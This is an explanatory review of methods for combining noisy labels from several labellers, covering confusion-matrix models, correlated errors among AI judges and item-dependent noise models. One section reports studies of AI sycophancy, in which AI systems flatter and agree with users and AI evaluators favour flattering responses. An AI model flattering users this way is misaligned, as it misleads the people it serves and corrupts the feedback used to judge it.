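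With more classes, the ambiguity is again about names. The labels may reveal that items fall into four groups and how each labeller treats each group, but not which group is "dog". Researchers first proved results of this kind using the frequency with which three labellers give each combination of labels. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, note that these three-way frequencies need far more jointly labelled items than the frequencies for pairs, by a factor that grows with the number of classes. They prove that pairs are enough under three conditions:

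1. Every class occurs.
2. Each labeller responds differently enough to each class. In technical terms, every confusion matrix has full rank, which fails if someone cannot tell two breeds of dog apart.
3. For each class, some labeller almost never gives that label to an item from another class.

One well-trained person can meet the third condition for every class, and nobody needs to know who that person is. However, this person must have labelled some of the same items as each of the other labellers, so the paper suggests giving every pair of labellers some items in common.

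The same paper has a second method for crowds without such reliable labellers, but its guarantee requires two separate groups of labellers, each with a specialist for every class. Ibrahim and Fu (2021) show in *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that one such group is enough if the frequencies for pairs of labellers who share no items can be filled in correctly.

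### When one labeller copies another

All of these guarantees assume conditional independence. Suppose three labellers are each right 70% of the time, but labeller 2 copies labeller 1. Their average product is 1, because they always agree. Each of them agrees with labeller 3 on 58% of items, which gives an average product of 0.16. The formula then gives

b1² = (1 × 0.16) / 0.16 = 1

b3² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 1 = 0.0256

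The estimated accuracy is 100% for labellers 1 and 2 and 58% for labeller 3, although all three are right equally often. A vote weighted by these estimates ignores labeller 3 and assigns complete certainty to answers that are wrong 30% of the time.

Adding a fourth labeller, who works alone and is also right 70% of the time, does not fix this. The best-fitting Dawid–Skene solution still gives the two copies an error rate of zero, so its labels are right on 70% of items. A majority vote that counted the copies as one person would be right on 78.4%.

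Partial copying can also harm methods that assume sources are independent. *Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2020) simulated one source and nine noisy copies of it, flipping 20% of the labels at random in each copy. The copying strongly affected the methods that assume independence, and a method without that assumption did better.

### Correct error rates, wrong answer

The independence assumption can mislead even when every labeller's error rates are known exactly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three AI judges, which are language models that evaluate items in place of people. Each judge votes 0 or 1, and the two classes are equally common. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, and judge 2 tends to vote against them. On one item, judge 1 votes 0 and the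 other two vote 1.

| | Probability if the truth is 0 | Probability if the truth is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 votes 0 | 0.085 | 0.720 |
| Judge 2 votes 1 | 0.028 | 0.383 |
| Judge 3 votes 1 | 0.980 | 0.255 |
| All three votes, assuming independence | 0.0023 | 0.0702 |
| All three votes, actual probability | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |

Assuming independence gives a 97% probability that the truth is 1, but the actual probability is 4%. Multiplying the separate probabilities doesn't account for how rarely judges 2 and 3 both vote 1 when the truth is 1.

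The example is extreme, because judges 1 and 3 are right less than 20% of the time and this pattern of votes occurs on about one item in 400. Across all eight patterns, the rule that assumes independence is right on 84% of items, and the best possible rule is right on 86%.

The paper's theoretical results show that the loss can be larger, even when every judge is better than chance. Suppose many judges check summaries for factual mistakes, and half of the summaries contain one. On each clean summary, 30% of the judges wrongly report a mistake. On flawed summaries, the judges tend to be right or wrong together: 90% of them spot the mistake in four-fifths of these summaries, and 90% miss it in the rest. Each judge is right on 70% of clean summaries and 74% of flawed ones.

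If 90% of the judges find no mistake, the summary is almost certainly flawed, because only about 70% of the judges pass a clean one. A rule that assumes independence treats the same votes as overwhelming evidence that the summary is clean, so it gets 10% of all summaries wrong, however many judges vote. A rule that accounts for the dependence makes almost no mistakes when there are many judges.

### Modelling the dependence

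Balasubramanian and colleagues' remedy is an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. If Jⱼ is judge j's vote and y is the true class, then

P(votes given y) ∝ exp(Σⱼ hⱼ(y) Jⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ Wⱼₖ(y) Jⱼ Jₖ)

The number hⱼ(y) sets how inclined judge j is to vote 1. The coupling Wⱼₖ(y) is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. When every coupling is zero, the judges are conditionally independent. When the couplings are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. When the couplings differ between classes, whether two judges agree is itself evidence about the class, so the best rule has extra terms for pairs of votes.

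The researchers tested these models with six AI judges on three tasks: deciding whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. They fitted the models with a form of EM, without using the true labels. The table gives the share of test items that each method labelled correctly, averaged over 20 trials.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same couplings for both classes | Ising model, separate couplings |
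|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The model with separate couplings gains seven or eight percentage points over the weighted vote. For six judges it has 43 free parameters, compared with 13 under independence, and the results in the table used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task. The paper does not establish when the fitting procedure finds the right values. In the toxicity task, the "true" label was whether at least half of a comment's human labellers had called it toxic, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

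A model with fewer dependencies between sources needs less data. In *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019) use unlabelled data to learn which sources depend on one another, exploiting the fact that most pairs may not. On real tasks, their method's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was up to 4.64 points out of 100 higher than that of methods that assume independence.

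### What is possible under arbitrary dependence

These models help only if the dependence has roughly the form they assume. Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues (2021) prove in *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources With Performance Guarantees* that if the dependence could take any form, and only the labels and each source's error rate are known, no way of combining the labels is guaranteed to beat the best single source. For example, if all the sources give identical labels, combining them adds nothing to what one source provides.

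Majority voting can be much less accurate than the best labeller. Nine labellers who are each wrong on 20% of items make an average of 1.8 mistakes per item. Five mistakes are enough to win a vote, so if every item with any mistakes has exactly five, the majority is wrong on 1.8/5 = 36% of items. With more labellers, the worst case approaches 40%, twice each labeller's error rate.

Disagreement rates help narrow down how often the majority label is wrong. If three labellers are each wrong on 20% of items and never disagree, their majority label is also wrong on 20%. If every pair disagrees on 40% of items, no two labellers are ever wrong together, so the majority label is always right.

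The 2021 paper turns this into a method that estimates each source's error rate from a small number of items with known answers, and how often the sources disagree from a large number of unlabelled items. The method then calculates the highest error a majority vote could have given these rates, and picks a group of sources for which this worst case is low. The researchers tested it on 45 image-classification tasks, using classifiers trained for related tasks as the sources. When the sources were inaccurate, the method was on average 15 percentage points more accurate than a Dawid–Skene model that also had some known answers.

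### Do people share mistakes?

The same paper calls independence a reasonable assumption when different people answer the same question. Working separately stops people from copying one another, but the same feature of a response can still influence them all.

Length is one such feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites three earlier papers in which labellers tended to choose the longer of two responses. This preference leads to a shared error when the longer response is worse by the standard the labellers are supposed to apply, but sometimes it is justified, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare AI models, warns, without giving a measurement, that voters may also favour a confident tone or more emojis when the information is no better.

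Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user or flatter them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical exchanges and one with live chats. Participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with 33% under an even split. People who chose it were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to report that their choice gave the most useful advice. A developer who treated these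 choices as votes for the most useful advice would be misled.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by contrast, found that human labellers preferred sycophantic responses only about half the time, while language models acting as evaluators preferred them about 75% to 85% of the time. The human result may differ from those of the two sycophancy experiments because participants there were rating a system that agreed with them personally. Labellers who compare responses to someone else's prompt have less reason to enjoy the flattery, so fewer of them may share the bias.

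AI judges also seem to have stronger preferences about formatting than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of responses, one with headings, bullets and bold type and the other in plain prose. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 13 points, so they may have had no preference. Four of the five AI judges chose it almost every time. The pattern for length is weaker. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o and people preferred different answers. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of them.

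### Why more labellers do not help

Suppose the longer response is the worse one in 30% of comparisons. Each labeller picks the better response 30% of the time in these comparisons and 80% of the time in the others. Apart from this shared bias towards longer responses, the labellers err independently.

| | One labeller correct | Majority of 3 correct | Majority of 25 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 80% | 90% | almost 100% |
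| Misleading comparisons | 30% | 22% | 2% |
| All comparisons | 65% | 69% | 70% |

Adding labellers removes independent mistakes but makes shared ones more consistent. Overall accuracy levels off at 70%, and the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong on misleading comparisons.

Estimating reliability makes this worse. With a large crowd, the Dawid–Skene model in effect takes the popular answer as the true one, so it would put a typical labeller's accuracy at about 77%, when it is really 65%. A labeller who ignored length and had an 80% chance of being right on every comparison would seem to be right only 62% of the time, because the popular answer is wrong on the misleading comparisons, and the model would therefore give the best labeller the lowest weight.

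Researchers who study AI judges measure this problem with an effective number of votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ between pairs, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As the number of judges grows, the number of independent judges they are worth approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product data, reports a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, so they are worth about 2.6 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.8. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members.

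*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when their vote was unanimous.

Choosing more varied judges helps only partly. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

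These figures are for AI judges, and people's errors may be less alike. But the same ceiling applies to any group with correlated errors. If ρ is 0.1, a group of any size is equivalent to fewer than ten independent labellers.

### Independence tests and trusted labels

Comparing estimates from different groups of labellers can reveal some dependence without any true labels. In the copying example with four labellers, applying the formula to labellers 1, 2 and 3 gives labeller 1 an estimated accuracy of 100%, while applying it to labellers 1, 3 and 4 gives 70%. If all four were independent, the two estimates would match, apart from sampling error.

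Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues propose a test of this kind. They conjecture that if all four groups of three give consistent estimates, the labellers' errors are uncorrelated. But the conjecture fails when every labeller is equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated, because all the groups then give the same estimates by symmetry. For example, every pair of the labellers who favour length agrees on 65% of comparisons, so every group of three gives an estimated accuracy of 77%, and the test does not detect that their errors are correlated.

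The same paper describes a test for independence that needs only three labellers. The share of items in a class must be a ratio of two whole numbers, so if the equations for independent labellers give an irrational share, the labellers' errors cannot be independent. The researchers acknowledge that the test has limited practical use, since real samples nearly always contain some correlation. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking whether judges' votes remain correlated after allowing for uncertainty about the true label, or comparing how well models with and without dependence between judges predict new votes. These checks can detect groups of judges who vote alike. A bias that affects everyone equally is much harder to find, because the labels look much as they would if the biased answer were correct.

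Trusted labels, which come from a source with good reason to be right, can expose this bias. Even 20 would normally be enough to show that a crowd's labels are reversed, since about 17 of them would differ from the combined labels in the earlier example. In the length example, if 100 randomly chosen comparisons had trusted labels, the majority of 25 labellers would be wrong on about 30 of them, whereas the Dawid–Skene model would predict almost no mistakes. Comparing the cases where the longer response is better with those where it is worse would then point to length as the cause. This works only if the trusted labellers do not share the bias. Experts who also favour longer responses would make many of the same mistakes as the crowd, so the check would understate the problem.

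## How do models learn from conflicting labels when some items attract more errors?

The Dawid–Skene model uses only the labels and ignores the content of the items. If a labeller calls a photograph of a dog a cat, the photograph still resembles thousands of others that labellers called dogs, and a classifier can learn that resemblance. Several methods therefore train a classifier while they estimate the labellers' error rates. The early ones keep the Dawid–Skene assumption that a labeller is equally reliable on every item in a class. That assumption is hard to drop because a difficult item and an unreliable labeller can produce the same labels.

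### Training a classifier and a noise model together

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) considers software that predicts whether a suspicious region in a medical image is cancerous. A biopsy can usually show whether it is, but biopsies are expensive and invasive, so developers often train such software on radiologists' opinions. In the paper's model, each radiologist has a sensitivity, the probability of recognising a cancerous region, and a specificity, the probability of recognising a harmless one. Together, these determine the radiologist's confusion matrix.

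The Dawid–Skene model uses the frequency of a class as every item's starting probability of belonging to it. Raykar and colleagues replace this with a classifier's prediction based on measurements of the region. The expectation step uses Bayes' theorem to combine the prediction with the radiologists' answers. The maximization step updates each radiologist's sensitivity and specificity, then retrains the classifier on the new probabilities.

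The classifier's prediction in effect counts as another label. Suppose it gives a region a 90% chance of being cancerous, or odds of 9 to 1. Two radiologists, each right 70% of the time on both cancerous and harmless regions, call the region harmless. Each answer multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.7, which leaves odds of 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance of cancer. If the classifier had started at 50%, the same two answers would have left a 16% chance.

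Raykar and colleagues first tested the method on 2,115 regions from mammograms with known biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists (two experts and three novices). They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random cancerous region above a random harmless one. On the training data, the AUC was 0.913 with joint training, 0.882 with majority labels and 0.915 with the biopsy results. In another comparison, estimating the labels before training the classifier gave an AUC of 0.884, compared with 0.905 for joint training.

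They also had a small dataset in which four real radiologists assessed 75 lesions in breast MRI scans. On lesions held out of training, the AUC was 0.879 with joint training, 0.828 with majority labels and 0.909 with biopsy results. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.05, although the difference between methods is a little more certain because they were compared on the same lesions. The labels inferred by joint training and by majority voting were almost equally good, with AUCs of 0.944 and 0.937, so these results are only modest evidence for joint training.

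The paper acknowledges that its noise model is not strictly true. Almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their answers are correlated, and some radiologists are better at finding particular kinds of lesion. Adding a classifier doesn't correct errors that labellers share. If most labellers favour longer responses, the classifier can learn that length predicts their choices, and its vote then reinforces their mistake.

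### One matrix for each source of labels

Neural networks allow a more direct version of joint training. The classifier outputs a probability p(k | x) for each possible true label k of item x. A confusion matrix for source j then converts these into the probability that the source would record label l:

P(j records l | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) θ(j, k, l)

The loss is the negative log of the probability that this formula gives to the recorded label. Training adjusts the classifier and all the matrices together to reduce the total loss. After training, the classifier can label new items without the matrices.

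For example, suppose the classifier gives a face a 90% chance of showing fear and a 10% chance of showing disgust. One labeller labels 30% of fearful faces as disgusted and 80% of disgusted faces correctly. The model predicts that this labeller will record disgust with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. If the labeller records disgust, the loss is 1.05. Without the matrix, the loss would be 2.30, and training would push the classifier much harder towards disgust.

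Zeng, Shan and Chen (2018), in *Facial Expression Recognition with Inconsistently Annotated Datasets*, use a matrix for each dataset instead of each person. They had noticed that two collections of photographs, AffectNet and RAF, label similar faces differently: some expressions that count as fear in AffectNet count as disgust in RAF. Their framework, IPA2LT, has three steps:

1. Train one classifier on each dataset.
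2. Use each classifier to label the other dataset, and use both to label a large set of unlabelled faces. Every face now has two labels, which may conflict.
3. Train a network called LTNet on all the faces, with a separate matrix for each dataset's human labels and for each classifier's predictions.

Each row of each matrix must contain probabilities that sum to 1. When the researchers replaced the matrices with ordinary network layers without this constraint, average accuracy on real faces fell from 71% to 29%. Without the constraint, the layer that feeds the matrices need not represent the true label.

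They also tested LTNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They made three copies of the training data and randomly changed 20% of the labels in the first, 30% in the second and 40% in the third. The table gives accuracy on test images with correct labels.

| Training labels and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 87.43% |
| Three noisy sets, LTNet | 87.23% |
| Three noisy sets, mixed together | 84.04% |
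| Majority label of the three sets | 82.95% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, two starting methods | 77.65% and 78.82% |
| Best single noisy set | 75.15% |

LTNet recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to noise, but mixing the labels recovers most of it. The low score for Dawid–Skene labels is surprising. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine categories, ideal weights would give the right label for about 87% of the training images, compared with about 84% for majority voting. A problem with fitting the Dawid–Skene model may therefore explain its result better than a weakness in estimating the labels before training.

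### Why fitting the labels is not enough

The loss in these networks has an identifiability problem, because different combinations of classifier confidence and labeller accuracy can fit the labels equally well. Suppose there are two classes, and labellers record "dog" for 80% of the photographs that look a certain way. A classifier that is certain these photographs show dogs fits if the labellers are right 80% of the time. A classifier that is 80% sure fits if the labellers never err, and one that is 90% sure fits if they are right 87.5% of the time, as do infinitely many other combinations.

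In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) choose among these solutions by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the trace of each labeller's matrix (the sum of the probabilities on its diagonal). If both classes behave like the dog photographs, the three solutions have traces of 1.6, 2 and 1.75, so the penalty is smallest for the one in which the classifier is certain and labellers are right 80% of the time. In general, the penalty is smallest for the least reliable labellers who could have produced the data.

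The paper proves that this recovers the true matrices if the model fits the labels perfectly and the average matrix is diagonally dominant. Diagonal dominance means that, averaged over labellers, each label is more likely for items of its own class than for items of any other class. The proof also assumes that every item has one true label. If the photographs were ambiguous and the labellers had made no mistakes, the penalty would still favour the solution with 80% accuracy, and the ambiguity would be counted as labeller error.

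Using CIFAR-10, Tanno and colleagues simulated four labellers who were right only 45% of the time on average. One guessed on some images, two confused particular categories, and one had the wrong names for the categories. The table compares classifiers trained on all four labels per image with classifiers trained on just one.

| Method | Four labels per image | One label per image |
|---|---|---|
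| Matrix for each labeller, with trace penalty | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| Matrix for each labeller, no penalty | 80.3% | 76.3% |
| Matrix for each labeller, fitted by EM | 70.5% | 53.4% |
| One matrix for all labellers | 68.8% | 59.9% |
| No noise model | 52.3% | 36.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from modelling labellers separately and training everything together. The trace penalty adds only about one percentage point, but with four labels per image it also roughly halves the error in the estimated matrices. The researchers suggest that deep networks already resist label noise to some extent, for reasons not yet explained. In tests on handwritten digits, all the methods became much less accurate once the average matrix was no longer diagonally dominant.

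Their real data were ultrasound images of the heart, which six sonographers and two non-experts sorted into six types of view. Without using any true labels, the model estimated that both non-experts were less skilled than the sonographers. Its estimates also showed that even good sonographers confuse two similar views. However, the researchers had kept only images on which three more experienced sonographers agreed. This gave them a standard for checking the results but removed the images that divided the experts, which were probably the hardest.

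Tanno and colleagues call it a limitation to assume that noise does not depend on the image, because labellers disagree mostly on difficult cases.

### Adding item difficulty

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, set out GLAD, the model mentioned earlier that gives each item its own difficulty. For labeller i and item j, the probability of a correct label is

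P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢβⱼ))

where α is the labeller's ability and β is the item's easiness. A labeller with ability 2 is right 95% of the time on an item with easiness 1.5, but only 60% of the time on one with easiness 0.2. For a labeller with ability 0.5, the figures are 68% and 52%. An ability of zero means guessing, and a negative ability means that the labeller tends to give the wrong answer. GLAD estimates the abilities, the easiness values and the true labels together, using a form of EM.

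Doubling every labeller's ability and halving every item's easiness leaves GLAD's predictions unchanged, so the labels alone cannot determine the scale of either. GLAD's priors set both scales by assuming typical values for ability and easiness.

The log-odds that a label is correct are αβ, the labeller's ability times the item's easiness, and this product is the weight of the labeller's vote. Easiness multiplies every vote on an item by the same amount, so when the two labels are equally common, it affects how confident the model is in the winning label but not which label wins. Modelling difficulty then changes the chosen labels only by improving the estimates of ability, since a mistake on a hard item counts less against a labeller than one on an easy item.

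One of the paper's simulations had 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half easy and half hard. All labellers were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper states that good labellers outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but with so many good labellers a majority vote would almost never be wrong. The reported error for majority voting is close to what one would expect if bad labellers outnumbered good ones by 25 to 1.

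If there were indeed 25 bad labellers for each good one, the Dawid–Skene model's difficulty can be explained by its reliance on each labeller's average accuracy. Over all the images, the bad labellers are right 77% of the time and the good ones 97.5%. Log-odds weights based on these averages make a good labeller's vote count about three times as much as a bad one's. On the hard images, the only ones where votes differ, a good labeller's vote should count about 18 times as much.

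GLAD also improved on majority voting with real labels. Whitehill and colleagues paid 20 people online to judge whether each of 160 photographs showed a smile of real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority voting, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 64%.

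GLAD is closely related to item response theory, a family of models for analysing exam answers, and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* continues this approach. In GLAD, easiness is always positive, so difficulty can move accuracy towards 50% but never makes a labeller with positive ability more likely to be wrong than right. GLAD therefore cannot represent a misleading item that most good labellers get wrong, such as a comparison in which the worse response is longer. It also cannot represent radiologists who specialise in different kinds of lesion, because its items differ only in how hard they are for everyone.

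### Noise that depends on the item

A more general model lets the whole pattern of errors vary from item to item. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, define a transition matrix T(x) for an item with features x. The entry Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that the recorded label is j when the true label is i. The recorded labels then follow

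P(recorded label j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) P(true label i | x)

Under class-conditional noise, T is the same for every item, so ten classes require a matrix of 100 numbers. Under input-dependent noise, each of those numbers becomes a function of the item, which may be an image with thousands of pixels. A blurred photograph of a dog can then have a higher error rate than a sharp one.

With one label per item, the data determine at most the left-hand side of the equation. Suppose that 60% of the items with certain features have label 1. All of these items might truly belong to class 1, with 40% of their labels flipped, or only 60% might belong to it, with no labels flipped. The second case can occur when labellers see more than the classifier does, as when radiologists examine a whole scan and the classifier receives only eight measurements. There are also intermediate possibilities. For example,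 80% of the items might belong to class 1, with a third of the labels in each class flipped. All these possibilities predict the same labels, so no amount of such data can distinguish between them.

Class-conditional noise is easier to identify because evidence about one item applies to its whole class. If 95% of the labels for some other group of items are 1, and label 1 is more likely for class 1 than for class 0, then no more than 5% of class 1 labels can be flipped. That rules out the 40% flip rate. To get an exact figure, researchers often assume that each class has an anchor point, an item that certainly belongs to it. The label frequencies for items like the anchor point then give the error rates for the class.

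De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) write in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* that class-conditional noise remains the standard assumption in this field. Label frequencies estimated at a single anchor point are unreliable, so their method finds a larger group of items that very consistently have the same label and counts the labels in that group. They claim the first guarantees for estimating the transition matrix from a limited number of items. If the group must contain at least a share γ of n items, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(γn), apart from a bias that arises when some of the group belong to other classes.

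They add that the class-conditional assumption works well in practice even when noise may vary between items. This may be because a model can get the probability of a label wrong and still choose the right label. Suppose a model assumes a 20% flip rate in both directions, but labellers mistake blurred dogs for cats 40% of the time. Labellers then mark 60% of these photographs "dog", and the model infers a 67% chance that each one shows a dog. That is too low, but the model still chooses "dog". If labellers mistake a rare breed for cats 60% of the time, the inferred chance is 33%, and the model chooses the wrong label.

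The choice of group also matters when noise varies. A method that selects the most consistently labelled dog photographs will tend to pick sharp ones of familiar breeds, and their error rate could be much lower than the rate for dog photographs in general.

Berthon and colleagues show that some popular methods for discarding noisy labels have a similar weakness. These methods train only on the items that the network currently fits best, assuming that wrong labels are harder to fit. The researchers generated points in three classes, with 40% of the labels wrong overall but far more errors in the upper part of the space than in the lower part. After ten passes through the data, the best-fitting half of the points came mainly from the lower part, so the network was learning little about the upper part, where the labels were worst.

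### What could make item-level noise identifiable?

Several independent labels for each item help. In the 60% example, if all the items belong to class 1 and each label has a 40% chance of being flipped, two labels for the same item agree 52% of the time. If no labels are flipped, they always agree. Even with several labels, T(x) is difficult to estimate for a single item, because it takes about 100 labels to measure the share of labellers who choose label 1 to within ten percentage points. In practice, a model must therefore combine evidence from similar items. Most preference datasets have just one label for each comparison.

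Extra labels also don't rule out the reversed solution, in which the less popular answer is the true one. With item-level noise, ruling it out requires assuming that people are right more often than wrong on every item, not just overall. That assumption is plausible for blurred photographs, but much less so for items with a feature that misleads nearly everyone.

Berthon and colleagues instead assume that each label comes with a confidence score, the probability that this particular label is correct. They then estimate the diagonal of the transition matrix as

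Tᵢᵢ(x) = (confidence in label i) × P(recorded label i | x) / P(true label i | x)

A network trained on the noisy labels supplies the first probability on the right. The second comes from the classifier they are training, so they update the classifier and the matrix in turn. They also need an anchor point for each class, and they assume that when a label is wrong, the item does not affect which wrong label is chosen. For example, a hidden tail might make a bird harder to identify, but the labeller would still confuse it with the same few species.

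In the 60% example, the confidence score is informative only for the items labelled 0. Those labels are all wrong if the truth is always 1 and 40% of the labels were flipped, but all correct if none were flipped. The items labelled 1 are labelled correctly in both cases. So this method also depends on comparing similar items.

It also depends on getting scores that measure correctness. Berthon and colleagues suggest using the output of the network that assigned the labels, which is reasonable if that network learned from reliable data. A network trained on the same noisy labels would give label 1 a score of about 60% in either case, because it estimates how often the label appears, not how often it is correct. People can report their own confidence, but this is an imperfect substitute. In the repeated comparisons described earlier, participants stuck to their strong preferences more often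 than their slight ones, but they could have been consistently wrong.

In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead assume that similar items have similar noise. They justify this with evidence that people tend to put things that look alike in the same class. If people mislabel an ambiguous photograph in a certain way, they will probably mislabel a near-copy the same way. The method adds a penalty when the transition matrix T(x) differs between neighbouring items that have the same recorded label. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on simulated input-dependent noise and on two image collections with real noise, Clothing1M and Food101N.

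The smoothness assumption is plausible for photographs but less so for text, where adding "not" can change the right answer while changing little else. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that smoothness should make T(x) unique given unlimited data, but smoothness alone cannot do this. A model in which no label is ever flipped has the same T(x) everywhere, so its T(x) is perfectly smooth, and it can fit any label frequencies by treating them as the true frequencies.

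An earlier step in the method rules out that solution by extracting a set of examples whose true labels it can infer with confidence. The network learns T(x) by comparing these inferred labels with the recorded ones, and the smoothness penalty helps extend the result to other items. The estimates for hard items are therefore only as good as the trusted examples near them. If most of the trusted examples are easy, as happened with the selection method that Berthon and colleagues tested, the model must extrapolate to the hard items, where error rates matter most.

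### Results on conflicting real labels

On simulated noise, LTNet came within 0.2 points of a network trained on correct labels. Its results were less impressive when Zeng and colleagues tested it on seven collections of real faces, each with labels from its own team of researchers.

| Training method | RAF | AffectNet | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet only | 79.5% | 56.5% | 69.4% |
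| RAF only | 85.1% | 44.7% | 62.4% |
| AffectNet and RAF merged | 83.3% | 56.6% | 69.8% |
| IPA2LT with LTNet | 86.8% | 55.1% | 70.6% |

Merging the datasets made the classifier worse on RAF than training on RAF alone, while LTNet did better on RAF than both. On average, though, LTNet was less than one point better than merging, even with about 1.2 million extra unlabelled faces, and it was 1.5 points worse on AffectNet.

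The AffectNet result has at least two possible explanations. LTNet's estimates of the true labels may be less accurate on AffectNet, or AffectNet's labels may follow a different convention, so that a classifier scores lower on them as it moves towards RAF's definitions. In the learned matrices, RAF's labels are the most reliable, which is plausible because RAF combined many people's judgements of each image while AffectNet used one person's. But if the two teams meant different things by "fear" and "disgust", reliability is the wrong way to describe the difference. *Label Distribution Learning on Auxiliary Label Space Graphs* (2020) similarly objects that Zeng and colleagues did not consider the ambiguity of the labels.

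Later comparisons do not settle whether a separate matrix for each source helps. *Facial Emotion Recognition with Noisy Multi-task Annotations* (2020) reports that its new method scored 87.90% on the CIFAR-10 test with three noisy sets of labels, compared with 87.23% for LTNet. A general-purpose loss function that resists wrong labels but does not model their sources scored 86.34%. The LTNet figure came from the 2018 paper, not from a new run, so small differences between these scores mean little.

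*Uncertainty-aware Label Distribution Learning for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) represents each face with a mixture of emotions instead of a single label. After training on inconsistently labelled faces, its method, LDLVA, averaged 69.62% on the AffectNet, RAF and SFEW collections, compared with 64.93% for IPA2LT. The results for IPA2LT with LTNet in the original IPA2LT paper average 66.72% on the same collections, so the improvement may be closer to three points than five. With either baseline, allowing for ambiguity appears to help more than treating every conflict as an error by one of the sources.

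Even so, combining datasets can reduce accuracy. *LA-Net* (2023), which uses the positions of facial features to reduce the effect of wrong labels, reports that training on RAF and AffectNet together lowered its accuracy by 2.71% on RAF and 1.66% on AffectNet. LDLVA's accuracy fell by 3.25% and 3.34% respectively. *Joint Training on Multiple Datasets with Inconsistent Labeling Criteria* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still describes effective joint training as a challenge.

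Comparisons between these methods also depend on how researchers choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. Clean labels make the choice easier, but a project that needs a noise model usually has few or none. *Facial Emotion Recognition with Noisy Multi-task Annotations* chose its settings without clean labels. *crowd-hpo* (2025) is a benchmark for choosing settings realistically, and covers about a dozen ways of learning from several labellers, including majority voting and the Dawid–Skene model. If researchers can compare settings only against labels from the same labellers, and those labellers share a mistake, the setting that looks best may be the one that reproduces the mistake.

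## How are outlying labellers detected, and what does removing them cost?

The methods so far keep every labeller but give the unreliable ones less influence. A cruder and very common alternative is to discard all of an unusual labeller's answers. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) cites a 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation so different from the others that it seems to come from "a different mechanism". A labeller's answers might be outliers because the labeller clicks without reading, or because they read more carefully than everyone else.

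At least four kinds of labeller can look unusual. A careless labeller, or spammer, answers without regard to the item. A biased labeller makes systematic mistakes that a statistician can correct, such as reading a scale upside down. An adversary gives wrong answers on purpose, perhaps in coordination with others. A dissenter follows the instructions carefully and reaches a different judgement.

### Test items with known answers

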